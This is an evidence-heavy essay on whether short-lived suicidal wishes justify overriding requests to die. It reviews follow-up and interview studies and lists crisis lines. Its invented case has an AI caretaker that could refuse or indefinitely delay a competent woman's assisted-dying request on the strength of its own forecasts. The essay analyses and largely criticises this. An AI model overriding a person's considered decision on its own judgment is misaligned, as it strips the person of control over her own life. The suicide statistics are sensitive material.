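# Transience of suicidal desire as grounds for treating requests to die as errors

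## The argument that a wish to die is usually a mistake

Anyone having thoughts of suicide can get help now by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contacting the local emergency services elsewhere.

About one person in four thinks about suicide at some point in life, according to *Myths about suicide*, by the British and Irish helpline charity Samaritans. Most of these people do not die by suicide, and for many the wish to be dead goes away. Suicide prevention relies on this, because helping someone through a crisis that is likely to pass may give them decades of life. The same fact can also support a much stronger conclusion, that a wish to die is usually a mistake about what the person wants, so anyone able to grant it may set it aside. Philosophers treat this as a question of paternalism, or interference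 with people's choices for their own good. The question becomes more acute if the decision belongs to an artificial intelligence that knows far more about the person, and about others like them, than any doctor or relative could.

### "Nine out of ten"

The most often quoted evidence is that nine out of ten people who survive a suicide attempt will not later die by suicide. This figure appears in *Attempters' Longterm Survival*, published by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's Means Matter project, which works to reduce suicidal people's access to lethal means. It is based on studies that followed people who had received medical care after an attempt. The project describes the figure as consistent with the observation that suicidal crises are often short-lived, even when longer-lasting problems lead to them.

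Prevention groups use the figure mainly to counter fatalism. Samaritans of New York's *Exploring myths + misconceptions* (2024) cites it against the belief that nobody can help a person who is determined to die. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Research & Suicide Prevention* gives a range of 85 to 95 percent, just after saying that someone who gets through the short, intense part of a crisis will probably not die by suicide. Other groups make the point without the figure. *Myths About Suicide*, from the British prevention resource Stay Alive, says the most intense feelings change after around 24 hours. Samaritans goes further, holding that most people who feel suicidal do not want to die but want their situation, or the way they feel, to stop.

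The slogan is an adequate reason to step in. A friend sitting up with someone at night needs only grounds for thinking that the night matters, not a theory of mistaken desire. But the slogan is based only on deaths by suicide. Someone who survives an attempt and goes on wanting to die for thirty years is still among the nine in ten who do not later die by suicide. AFSP writes that the survivors "go on to engage in life", which a count of deaths cannot establish.

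The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health also cautions that a past attempt remains one of the strongest risk factors for suicide, and that most people in the United States who die by suicide had made no earlier attempt. Studies of survivors therefore never include these people.

### Thoughts, acts and requests

The evidence covers several different things, and writers often quote findings about one of them in support of a claim about another.

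| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wish to die | Any desire to be dead, whether or not the person intends to act on it |
| Suicidal ideation | Thoughts of ending one's own life, from passing thoughts to a plan |
| Suicide attempt | A non-fatal act meant, at least in part, to end one's life |
| Self-harm | Deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the intent |
| Request to die | A wish to die put to someone else who could grant, delay or refuse it |

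A wish to die is *transient* if it ends within a stated time while the person is still alive, and *persistent* if it remains or keeps returning after that time. A wish that lasts four months is therefore persistent by a one-month standard but transient by a one-year standard.

Far more people consider suicide than die by it. More than 13 million American adults seriously considered suicide in a single year, about 4 million planned an attempt and nearly 2 million made one, according to federal figures in Healio (2024). *A National Strategy for Suicide Prevention* (2024), from the hospital association HAP, reports more than 49,000 suicide deaths in the country in 2022. The two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same people, but they imply that roughly 260 people seriously considered suicide for every one who died.

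People who attempt suicide are a small minority of those who think about it. The psychiatrist Rachel Gibbons (2024) notes in *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide* that after a survived attempt, the person and those around them can recognise distress that had gone unseen. A wish to die that fades after such recognition may not be a good guide to whether a wish nobody has noticed would also fade.

Many follow-up studies count self-harm of every kind, but Stay Alive points out that many people harm themselves to cope with difficult feelings and are not thinking about suicide. Including people who never wanted to die raises the survival rate without showing that anyone's wish to die has passed.

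The slogan fits requests to die even less well. Someone who makes such a request has told another person about the wish and is waiting for an answer, often because of an illness that will not pass within a month. Gibbons observes that suicides themselves appear to be either impulsive or premeditated, some of them over long periods. If suicides differ in this way, applying findings about sudden crises to a considered request requires separate evidence.

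### An invented case

Ruth is 58. For six years she has had a painful illness that her doctors can ease but not cure, and her husband died five months ago. She survived a suicide attempt in her twenties, and for years afterwards she told friends she was glad to be alive. An AI caretaker runs her household and coordinates her medical care. The law where she lives allows assisted dying, in which a clinician helps a person die at that person's request. But no request goes forward without the caretaker's agreement, and the caretaker would also step in if she tried to end her life herself.

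Ruth asks the caretaker to be allowed to die and says she has thought about it for a long time. The caretaker has records of a great many people like her who made the same request and were made to wait. Two years later, nine in ten of them were alive and no longer wanted to die.

No study gives that last figure for people like Ruth. It is invented for the story and deliberately high, to make the caretaker's argument as strong as possible.

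### The four steps

The case for setting Ruth's request aside runs as follows.

1. Most wishes to die pass.
2. A wish that will pass does not represent what the person really wants or values.
3. A much better informed AI can tell which wishes will pass.
4. So the AI may discount the request.

Supporting the claim that most wishes to die pass requires specifying a group and a time limit, and measuring the wish itself. Survival is a poor substitute for that measurement. The wish must also end, not just subside for a while. Samaritans of New York describes the desire to die as waxing and waning, and Stay Alive accepts that some people continue to consider suicide at times. Whether such a wish counts as having passed depends on when somebody asks. Why wishes pass also matters. If most of them end because someone offered treatment or company, a caretaker that only says no and waits cannot count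 on the same result.

Step 2, from "it will pass" to "it isn't what she really wants", is the argument's main philosophical claim, and as a general principle it is false. A bereaved man's wish to be left alone for a week will pass, but it is still what he wants that week and a good reason to leave him alone. So the step works only if the wish has some defect besides being short-lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide lists several candidates: the decision may be impulsive, the person may have trouble grasping that death is final, and depression can distort estimates of how the future will go. It also lists transience and ambivalence, which is having a wish to live and a wish to die at the same time. It adds that a mental illness does not by itself make anyone irrational or incompetent to choose. On this reading, a wish's transience is at most a symptom of an error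 that someone still has to identify.

In a 1975 account quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Brandt offered a test that might identify mistaken wishes to die. A person considering suicide is choosing between possible futures, some shorter and some longer. The rational choice is the one the person would make with "optimal use of information" and with all of their desires taken into account. A very well informed AI might help apply this test, but its forecast that Ruth will feel differently in two years would not show that she would choose differently today if she were told everything. She might believe the forecast completely and still judge that two more years of pain are not worth enduring.

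*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on AI assistance, also defends interfering with a desire because it is transient, though in a milder setting. It distinguishes the values in a person's life plan from their momentary preferences, and it allows an AI to act on the life plan when the two conflict. Its example is someone who, while sober, doesn't want to send certain messages but knows they will want to if they get drunk. An AI that blocks the messages follows a judgement the person has already made about sending them. Ruth has made no such judgement about her present request. Her gladness in her twenties counts for something, but she had not yet lived with the illness.

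Step 3 requires knowledge about individuals, but the nine-in-ten figure in the story is only a base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a group. A caretaker that knew only the base rate would treat all ten people alike and be wrong about one of them. To do better, it would have to identify that person. Humans perform poorly on related tasks. Gibbons cites a British inquiry into deaths by suicide which found that, where clinicians had filled in a risk assessment at the last contact, 83 percent of the ratings were low risk or none. This finding does not refute a claim about a much better informed AI, but it does mean that clinicians' current performance is not evidence for that claim.

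The conclusion also requires a premise missing from the list, that a mistaken wish gives someone else the authority to override it. People marry badly and waste their savings, but this gives no one the authority to stop them. Death, however, is irreversible and closes off every other good, and many clinicians think this is enough to justify overriding a wish to die. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), calls their view the Paternalistic Presumption. It holds that a person's suicidal thoughts, plans or conduct give others sufficient reason to intervene, and that anyone who would hold back must justify doing so.

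Cholbi rejects the presumption on empirical grounds. Intervention against someone's will has to reach people who are likely to die by suicide, it has to work, and work better than help the person accepts, and it has to leave their life better overall. He thinks many interventions fail at least one of these tests. The first test counts against coercing people for having suicidal thoughts, since nearly all of them would have lived anyway. It is a weaker objection to the caretaker refusing Ruth, because she will die if the caretaker agrees. The last test applies to her in full, so keeping her alive is justified only if the longer life is better for her than the shorter one she asked for.

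### What "discount" can mean

The word in step 4 covers three different responses. The caretaker could *delay*, telling Ruth the date on which it will ask her again. It could *give the request less weight*, treating it as one piece of evidence about what she wants, alongside her earlier statements and the forecast. Or it could *refuse for good*, whatever she says later.

Transience best supports delay, because the way to find out whether a wish will pass is to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar "no regrets" case for temporary prevention, which holds that when nobody can be sure a choice is rational, it is better to delay a clear-headed person for a while than to let a confused one die. This is soft paternalism, which interferes only until it is settled whether the choice is voluntary and informed, whereas hard paternalism overrides a choice known to be both.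 But delay prolongs Ruth's pain, and a caretaker that postpones every time she asks has in effect refused her.

Giving the request less weight requires evidence about Ruth herself, because the caretaker is now judging how well her words express her values. Transience supports permanent refusal least. Suppose Ruth is the tenth person, and after two years she asks again in the same terms. The forecast has failed in her case, so continuing to refuse her needs another justification.

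The "no regrets" reasoning also assumes that the person will be able to choose again. With human guardians that is usually true, because they cannot prevent a suicide forever. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Any person/mind should have the right to suicide*, the opening writer accepts that a friend or guardian may always intervene, because they will not always be there. An AI caretaker could bring about the world the writer fears, in which intervention never ends.

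### How close anyone comes to this argument about AI

No published work appears to combine all four steps into an argument about an advanced AI. The argument above draws together parts that different authors defend, or merely raise, for their own purposes.

*Devil's Offers* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes closest to this argument. He argues that human choice is fragile, that people underestimate how far they could trust a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that cared about them, and that such a system "may not offer certain choices". This resembles the last two steps, but he cites no evidence about how long wishes to die last. He is also more cautious about stopping people who already have a dangerous power than about withholding it. A commenter on the essay wanted safeguards against suicide "on a whim" and proposed that the system simply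 decline to help, whereas Ruth's caretaker would also step in.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a different premise, that suicide is among the clearest ways for a person to permanently lose the ability to set goals. Its examples are deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, so it is concerned with AI that draws people towards suicide. A caretaker could still use this premise to argue that by refusing Ruth it protects her power to choose everything else. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on designing AI to support human flourishing, lists as an open problem when a system may resist a user's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing.

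At least one design proposal, *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), would instead give AI agents a worldview in which respect for human choice outranks the preservation of life. The AI would act on its own values only when it cannot know the person's choice, for instance because the person is unconscious or in shock. That exception would not apply to Ruth, who is awake and has said what she wants.

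People have already tried AI agents in decisions about life support, though in the opposite role. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants worked with an agent meant to speak for them if they no longer could. Some wanted it to counteract relatives whose judgement was clouded by emotion, and one hoped that doctors would respect a wish not to have life prolonged. Another participant agreed with the agent's answers in four of the scenarios but still thought the decision too painful for a bot to make.

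## How many people who survive an attempt later die by suicide

The nine-in-ten figure comes from cohort studies, in which researchers choose a group of people, usually hospital patients, and check years later who has died and from what. The results support the figure for roughly the first ten years. Over several decades, the proportion who die by suicide is sometimes above one in ten, and in some groups of patients it is much higher.

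### Pooled estimates

The broadest evidence comes from reviews that combine many cohorts. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reported the median result from 90 studies. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, calculated weighted averages from 177 eligible papers. Both reviews covered self-harm in general, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately included people who had not meant to die. Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt*, used 41 studies to produce the first meta-analytic estimate for suicide attempts alone.

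| Review | Starting event | Died by suicide within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Self-harm | about 2% | – | about 7% (after more than 9 years) |
| Carroll and colleagues | Self-harm | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Demesmaeker and colleagues | Suicide attempt | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

The 2022 estimates for attempts are higher than the 2014 estimates for self-harm at every follow-up point. Part of the gap probably comes from people in the self-harm studies who never wanted to die, so the figures for attempts are the relevant ones here. The reviews also drew on different studies. The ten-year estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 5.2 to 10.4 percent. "Nine in ten" is a fair description of the share who do not die by suicide in the first decade, although the top of that range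 would put the share just under 90 percent.

The risk is highest in the first year after an attempt. In the figures for attempts, 2.8 percent of survivors die by suicide in that year, then an average of about 0.7 percent a year over the next four years and under 0.4 percent a year over the five after that. Part of this decline may be due to the wish to die fading. But the average would fall even if nobody's wish changed, because the people in most danger tend to die early, and those who remain were at lower risk from the beginning.

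In Carroll and colleagues' review, the proportion of people who die by suicide after an attempt is only 0.3 percentage points higher at ten years than at five. The two estimates come from different studies, so the small difference does not mean that suicides almost stop after year five. Researchers who kept following the same people found many later deaths.

The averages also depend heavily on who is in a cohort. Carroll and colleagues estimated the one-year suicide rate at 2.7 percent for men and 1.2 percent for women. The rate was about twice as high in older cohorts as in younger ones. Age and sex together explained 69 percent of the variation between studies. More than three-quarters of the papers came from Europe and none came from Africa.

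Several recent cohort studies have found lower figures than the reviews. *Suicide risk following hospital attendance with self-harm* (Griffin, Corcoran and colleagues, 2023; summarised by Ireland's National Suicide Research Foundation, 2026) linked the records of 23,764 people who had gone to hospital after self-harm between 2015 and 2017 to national suicide records, and found that 0.9 percent had died by suicide within 12 months. *Five-Year Outcomes of First Suicide Attempts* (Nicolau-Subires, Irigoyen-Otiñano and colleagues, 2025) followed 387 people in Lleida, Spain, after a first attempt, and found that 7 of them (1.8 percent) died by suicide within five years. It is uncertain whether these lower figures reflect better care or milder cases. Carroll and colleagues found no evidence that papers from 2000 onwards reported fewer suicides than older ones.

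### Following people for decades

*Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* (Suominen, Isometsä and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the longest follow-ups. The study traced 98 of 100 consecutive patients over the 37 years after a Helsinki hospital treated them for self-poisoning in 1963. Thirteen of the 98 (13 percent) had died by suicide, including 7 of the 27 men and 6 of the 71 women. Eight of the 13 died at least 15 years after the attempt, so a ten-year study would have missed most of the deaths. Because the sample was small, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 21 percent. Some other deaths were of undetermined cause, and counting them as suicides would raise the proportion in the sample to 16 percent.

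A smaller share died by suicide in a larger Swedish cohort. In *Long-term risk factors for suicide in suicide attempters*, Probert-Lindström, Berge and colleagues (2020) followed 1,044 people for 21 to 32 years after they were admitted to a medical ward for a suicide attempt. Of these, 7.2 percent died by suicide, almost half of them more than five years after the attempt.

The same researchers had scores on a scale of suicidal intent, which measures how seriously a person meant to die. High scores predicted suicide only within the first five years, whereas psychosis, major depression and earlier attempts were still risk factors after that. One explanation is that the state of mind behind a particular attempt fades, while an underlying illness keeps causing new crises. If so, a wish to die may be short-lived each time and still recur over a lifetime.

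The largest long follow-up, *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder* (Tidemalm, Långström and colleagues, 2008), covered 39,685 people whom Swedish hospitals had admitted after an attempt between 1973 and 1982, and followed them for 21 to 31 years. The suicide rate differed between groups of patients, but overall the deaths in the results add up to 4,411 suicides, or 11.1 percent. This total includes some deaths that may not have been suicides, because the researchers thought that leaving them out would underestimate the rate.

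| Diagnosis at the time of the attempt | Men who died by suicide | Women who died by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 38.5% | 24.1% |
| Bipolar and unipolar disorder | 35.7% | 20.1% |
| Anxiety disorder | 19.8% | 11.0% |
| Other depressive disorder | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| Alcohol abuse or dependence | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| No psychiatric diagnosis within a year | 11.2% | 7.1% |
| Adjustment disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder | 9.4% | 6.7% |

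Among the men, only those with adjustment disorder (a reaction to a stressful event) or post-traumatic stress disorder had suicide rates below one in ten. More than a fifth of the men with schizophrenia died by suicide within a year. These patients entered hospital more than forty years ago, and all of them were ill or injured enough to be admitted, so the exact percentages may not hold today. Still, the rates differ too much between diagnoses to use one base rate for everyone, and "nine in ten" would be the wrong starting estimate for these men.

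The table also raises a problem for using transience as the sign of a mistaken wish. The patients with the highest long-run risk have severe illnesses that, in some episodes, can badly distort judgement. If transience marked the error, a wish to die during a brief crisis after a bereavement would be more mistaken than one that psychosis had sustained for years. Most clinicians would be at least as worried about the judgement of the person with psychosis.

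### The Golden Gate Bridge study

Nearly all cohorts consist of people who attempted suicide and survived. A much-quoted exception is Richard Seiden's 1978 study, which followed 515 people who were restrained from attempting suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco between its opening in May 1937 and the end of 1971. Seiden wanted to test a common objection to building a barrier there, that people would just go somewhere else. For comparison, he followed 184 people treated in a large hospital's emergency room after attempts elsewhere in 1956 and 1957.

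By the end of 1971, 25 of the 515 (4.9 percent) had died by suicide. This is good evidence against the belief that a person determined to die will do so whatever anyone does. Of these follow-up studies, this one is also the closest to the position of Ruth's caretaker, because someone prevented the act instead of treating its consequences.

Later accounts add that Seiden followed these people for about 26 years, which PsychiatryOnline gives as the average and MDedge, in an article more sceptical of the barrier, gives as the median. MDedge says that 94 percent had not died by suicide. According to PsychiatryOnline, the 94 percent were alive or had died of natural causes, which also excludes people who died in other violent ways.

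The 26-year median follow-up appears to be a mistake in the original paper. The study period lasted 34 years and 7 months, so half of the group would have had to go to the bridge before the middle of 1945 to have more than 26 years of follow-up. The paper's table, which sorts the 515 people into five-year groups, instead puts the median case near the end of 1963, about 26 years after the bridge opened. Seiden seems to have used the time from the opening to the attempt instead of the time from the attempt to the end of the study. The actual median follow-up was about eight years.

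The mistake changes the suicide rate as well. To compare studies of different lengths, researchers count person-years, the number of people multiplied by the years each was under observation. The longer follow-up gives:

- 515 people × about 26.6 years = about 13,690 person-years
- 25 deaths ÷ 13,690 person-years = 183 suicides per 100,000 person-years

Using the midpoint of each five-year group in the table gives a much higher rate:

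- total follow-up = about 4,950 person-years, or 9.6 years per person on average
- 25 deaths ÷ 4,950 person-years = about 505 suicides per 100,000 person-years

This is a recalculation from the paper's own table, and nobody appears to have published the correction before. It is approximate because it relies on midpoints and on only 25 deaths. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 330 and 750.

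The corrected suicide rate for people stopped at the bridge is close to what other studies have found. In *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings*, Wang, Swaraj and colleagues pooled 115 studies of people who had left emergency departments or general wards after presenting with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The average was 483 suicides per 100,000 person-years. The Helsinki cohort had 13 suicides in 2,801 person-years, or 464 per 100,000. The uncorrected rate for people stopped at the bridge was well under half the pooled average, which made a single interruption seem unusually effective.

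The match with the pooled average is loose. That average gives small studies considerable weight, and dividing all the deaths in Wang and colleagues' review by all the person-years yields only about 297 per 100,000. Studies published between 2010 and 2018 averaged 329. Compared with either of these lower figures, the suicide rate among the people at the bridge looks higher. Seiden's main finding still holds, since most of the people who were stopped did not die by suicide while he was following them. But he followed half of them for eight years or less, and the study cannot support a claim about the following 25 years.

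### Small risks that are far above normal

In the Irish figures, 99 in 100 people did not die by suicide in the year after going to hospital, but NSRF puts their risk at 81 times that of the general population. These figures are consistent because suicide is rare in the general population, so the absolute risk (the share of the group who died) can be small even when the relative risk (compared with other people) is high.

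Absolute and relative risk can rank people in opposite orders. Irish men were more likely than women to die by suicide within the year (1.3 percent versus 0.6 percent). But the women's relative risk was about twice as high (136 times normal versus 69 times for men) because suicide is much less common among women in general.

Relative risk also shrinks as the follow-up gets longer, because the risk of suicide is highest in the early months. Noghrehchi, Buckley and Cairns (2025), in *The risk of death after hospitalisation following intentional self‐poisoning*, studied 48,951 people in New South Wales, Australia. Suicide was about 60 times as common as expected in the first year, but 25 times as common over the whole follow-up. *What happens after self-harm?*, a study of Northern Ireland's self-harm registry, reports that 1.3 percent of people died by suicide and that the group's risk was 24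 times that of people who had not gone to hospital for self-harm.

Relative risk is useful to a health service deciding where to offer help, because it identifies people for whom prevention could do a great deal. Predicting one person's future requires the absolute risk. Quoting only "81 times" makes death by suicide sound likely after self-harm, which it is not, and quoting only "99 in 100" wrongly suggests that the danger ends once the person leaves hospital.

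### The people whom survivor studies leave out

Bostwick and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide*, set out to count people who die at their first attempt, whom studies of survivors leave out. They used linked medical and coroners' records from Olmsted County, Minnesota, to find 1,490 people whose first known attempt, fatal or not, was between 1986 and 2007, and tracked deaths through 2010.

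Of the 1,490 people in the study, 81 (5.4 percent) died by suicide. Forty-eight of them, or 59 percent, died at the first attempt. Of the 1,442 who survived it, 33 (2.3 percent) later died by suicide. Starting the count with survivors would therefore have missed most of the suicides. Even with the first-attempt deaths included, almost 95 percent of the people did not die by suicide during the follow-up, so the slogan is still numerically correct for this county.

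Estimates of the missing share, the suicides that occur at a first attempt, range from about a third to 79 percent. A Finnish study that Bostwick and colleagues cite examined all 1,400 suicides in the country in one year and found that 56 percent were first attempts. Nicolau-Subires, Irigoyen-Otiñano and colleagues in Lleida cite the estimate of 79 percent, but their 2026 paper, *Risk Factors for First-Attempt Suicide Fatalities*, found that 38 of the 117 suicides in their own hospitals' registry, about a third, were first attempts. The registry covers people the hospitals treated, so it probably misses many who died before reaching one.

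The answer also depends on what counts as an earlier attempt. In Ireland, *Advancing early detection of suicide* (2024) traced 1,809 people who had died by suicide and found that 22 percent had previously gone to hospital after self-harm. Carroll and colleagues estimated that about half of people who die by suicide have harmed themselves before, whether or not they were treated. By either figure, many people who die by suicide could never have appeared in a hospital cohort.

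Studies of later suicide among young people who self-harm can exclude more deaths from the first episode than they count afterwards. Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, identified Swedes aged 10 to 24 who had a first hospital-treated episode of self-harm. They excluded 366 who died by suicide during that episode. Of the 77,647 who remained, 205 died by suicide in the following year.

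Survivors' later lives would be a good guide to what the dead would have gone on to want if the two groups were alike. In Minnesota they differed in sex and age. Men made up 77 percent of those who died at the first attempt but 37 percent of the whole cohort, and those who died were older on average. But once Bostwick and colleagues accounted for the means used, age and sex no longer predicted death at the first attempt. This suggests circumstance decided many of the outcomes, in which case survivors resemble the dead more closely than the raw comparison implies. However, the study did not measure how strongly anyone wanted to die. The Swedish scores for suicidal intent predicted death over the next five years, which is a reason to think the strength of the wish also plays a part.

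Hospital studies also have an opposite bias, because they miss the many people who attempt suicide and never tell a doctor. If those attempts were less serious, a smaller share of these people may die by suicide later, and the published percentages would be too high for attempts in general. Nobody can tell from hospital records how far the two biases cancel out.

### What a count of deaths does not measure

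In the Lleida cohort, 144 of the 387 people (37 percent) made another attempt within five years, and 40 of them made three or more. Because the measure behind the slogan covers only deaths by suicide, 98 percent of this group count as successes, including most of those who acted again on a wish to die.

That repetition rate is higher than most. In *Risk of suicide attempt repetition after an index attempt*, De la Torre Luque, Pernau and colleagues (2023) reviewed 110 studies with 248,829 people. One in five attempted suicide again, and the proportion rose steadily with the length of the study. The true figure is probably higher, because hospital records do not capture every act. In a trial described by Carroll and colleagues, 11 percent of patients had a record of harming themselves again within a year, but 18 percent reported doing so.

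The Lleida results also give some of the better evidence that many crises pass. The health system recorded no further attempt by most people. Among those with an adjustment disorder, 28 percent tried again, compared with 40 percent of those with a depressive disorder. Nicolau-Subires and colleagues take this to mean that many first attempts come from an acute crisis after a recent stressful event, not from a lasting disorder. Repeat attempts are a better measure than deaths of whether a wish to die has returned, but they miss anyone who wishes to be dead and doesn't act on it.

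Ruth, who survived an attempt in her twenties, would count as a success in any of these cohorts, but the data would not include her request to die. The data also don't show whether survivors are glad to be alive, which researchers can learn only by asking them.

Many people who survive an attempt later die of other causes. In the Swedish cohort of 1,044, more than a third had died by the end, and deaths from other causes outnumbered suicides by about four to one. In New South Wales, Noghrehchi and colleagues attributed a third of the years of life lost to suicide, 37 percent to natural causes and 22 percent to accidental poisoning. Deaths from accidental poisoning were 30 times as common as in the general population, and the researchers suspect that some were really suicides. Death certificates may therefore understate the number of suicides, and people who did not die by suicide may still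 have died early.

Survivors' outcomes also depend partly on the help they received. In Minnesota, 69 percent of people who survived a first attempt had a psychiatric follow-up appointment, and after adjustment for other factors, their odds of later dying by suicide were about a fifth of the odds for those without one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the appointments may not explain the whole difference. Trials and other intervention studies provide firmer evidence. De la Torre Luque and colleagues found that psychotherapy cut the odds of another attempt by about 60 percent. *The Effect of a Nationwide Aftercare Program for Self-Harm Presentations* (2026) reports that patients in ordinary care received aftercare within 90 days in 60 percent of 90,413 episodes. The published survival rates are therefore averages over people who were offered treatment and people who were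 not.

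## How long the intention to die lasts

The follow-up studies begin after an attempt. Other researchers have asked survivors about the time before it, and many describe minutes rather than days. These studies timed different things, and the best known started timing at the decision to act, however long the person had already wanted to die. Prevention groups cite the intervals as evidence that suicidal crises are brief. The intervals seem to help the case for setting aside Ruth's request only if they include the whole time the person wanted to die, since a wish that arises and leads to an act within ten minutes looks like a poor guide to what anyone values.

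### What the interview studies timed

The most quoted figures come from Houston, Texas. For *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001) interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly lethal attempts, most of them within a week of the attempt. Thirty-six people (24 percent) said less than five minutes had passed between deciding on suicide and making the attempt, and seven of those said one second. Harvard School of Public Health's *When?* adds that another 47 percent said an hour or less, which would mean about seven in ten acted within an hour of deciding. The journal article reports only the five-minute figure.

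Someone who thought about suicide every day for a year, then decided one afternoon and acted at once, would be counted in the five-minute group.

In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6 percent) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide and the attempt, and 74.4 percent said that ten minutes or less had passed between the decision and the attempt. "First thought" meant the first persisting thought in the current crisis, not the first in the person's life. Of the 39 people who went from thought to attempt within ten minutes, 27 had attempted suicide before.

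In Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues' *Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients* (2020), about 40 percent of 57 people who had recently attempted suicide did so less than five minutes after deciding to. The answers formed two clusters, which ScienceAlert reports as under five minutes and over three hours. The time people spent contemplating suicide split the same way, so an average would describe hardly anyone in the study.

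In *From decision to action*, Paashaus, Forkmann and colleagues (2021) measured the time between decision and attempt in 118 hospital patients. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* grouped 2,274 people by how long before their attempt their suicidal thoughts had developed.

| Study | People | From first current thought to attempt | From decision to attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
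| Simon and colleagues | 153 | – | 24% under 5 minutes |
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | 82 | 48% within 10 minutes | 74% within 10 minutes |
| Cáceda and colleagues | 57 | clusters under 5 minutes and over 3 hours | about 40% under 5 minutes |
| Paashaus and colleagues | 118 | – | 36% within 5 minutes, 44% within 10 minutes, 73% within 3 hours |
| *The characteristics of the suicide attempter* | 2,274 | 60% on the same day | – |

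Results differ even for the same interval, the time between deciding and acting. In Innsbruck, 74 percent of patients acted within ten minutes of deciding, but only 44 percent did in Paashaus and colleagues' study. The gap may be partly due to differences between the patients. People may also disagree about what counts as deciding, since such a decision doesn't always happen at an identifiable moment.

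Every interval in the table ends with the attempt, so the figures measure how quickly people acted on a wish to die. None of the studies recorded when that wish stopped. Someone who acted four minutes after the first thought may have gone on wanting to die for months.

The studies also leave out everyone whose thoughts passed without an attempt. Deisenhammer and colleagues point out that a patient whose call to a friend had brought help in time would not have been in their sample. Even so, 63 of their 82 patients had been in contact with someone between the first thought and the attempt, mostly by telephone and mostly with a partner, relative or friend. Other people may therefore have had a chance to help even when the interval was short.

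### Whether a fast attempt is an impulsive one

Many writers call these fast attempts impulsive, meaning that the person did not think about them beforehand. Anestis, Soberay and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior*, argue that this is rarely if ever true, because a suicide attempt is too frightening and physically distressing to make without forethought. They pooled studies of trait impulsivity, a lasting disposition to act rashly, and found only a small relationship with suicidal behaviour. They explain this relationship by suggesting that impulsive people go through more painful and frightening experiences, which make the act less daunting. Psychiatric Times' *Impulsivity and Suicide Risk* reports that they pooled 70 studies, and says that research does not support how clinical lists of warning signs describe impulsivity.

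*Delineating impulsivity-based pathways to suicide deaths* (2025) cites evidence on the other side from psychological autopsies, in which researchers reconstruct a dead person's life, usually by interviewing relatives. These studies consistently report higher trait impulsivity in people who died by suicide than in living people. But the relatives know how the person died, which may affect what they remember.

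This dispute about personality has little bearing on how quickly people act, since a cautious person can act quickly on something they have considered for years. Deisenhammer and colleagues found no difference in trait impulsivity between patients who acted within ten minutes of the first thought and those who took longer. Paashaus and colleagues found none either, with cutoffs of five minutes, ten minutes or three hours.

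It is harder to tell whether a particular attempt was unplanned. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that people in their five-minute group might have worked out earlier how they would act, without deciding to do so. They reply, following a 1980 study, that so short an interval suggests the act did not result from a plan. This reply is weak, because someone who already has a plan needs very little time to carry it out. Their figures also suggest earlier thought. Before the attempt, about 14 of the 36 people in this group had told someone they were considering suicide or had left clues, and Simon and colleagues think most of this probably happened before the decision. About 15 of the 36 had attempted suicide before.

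Suicidal thinking can begin years before an attempt. *The forever decision* (Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 Dutch people who had survived a recent suicide attempt. All of them had thought about suicide before the crisis that led to it. Half had first done so by the age of 15, and their average age at the interview was 33. Most had taken some preparatory step, often long before the attempt, and the median participant had chosen a method six years earlier. The participants were not typical of everyone who attempts suicide, since 23 had made more than one attempt and nearly all were receiving psychological care, so the study cannot establish how common such a long history is. There is practical reason for hope in a process that takes years, because other people have many chances to ask about it. Most participants felt that nobody had taken their suicidal thoughts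 seriously enough.

People with such a history may still say they had no plan. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, asked more than 1,500 people online a few yes-or-no questions about suicide, then followed up with detailed ones. Many who denied ever making a plan then reported planning steps. Single questions also misclassified attempts, since 11 percent of those who said they had attempted suicide described something that did not meet the standard definition. "Unplanned" in a survey may therefore mean only that the person did not think of their preparations as a plan.

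Studies have not found that people who attempted suicide quickly had less of a suicidal history than people who acted slowly, although they should have had less if fast attempts mostly came from crises in otherwise untroubled lives. In *The characteristics of the suicide attempter*, people whose thoughts had arisen on the day of the attempt were more likely than the others to have a record of suicidal behaviour. In the Innsbruck and Houston studies, and in Paashaus and colleagues' study, the fast and slow groups did not differ reliably. If we know only that someone acted within minutes, we can therefore infer almost nothing about whether they had wanted to die before.

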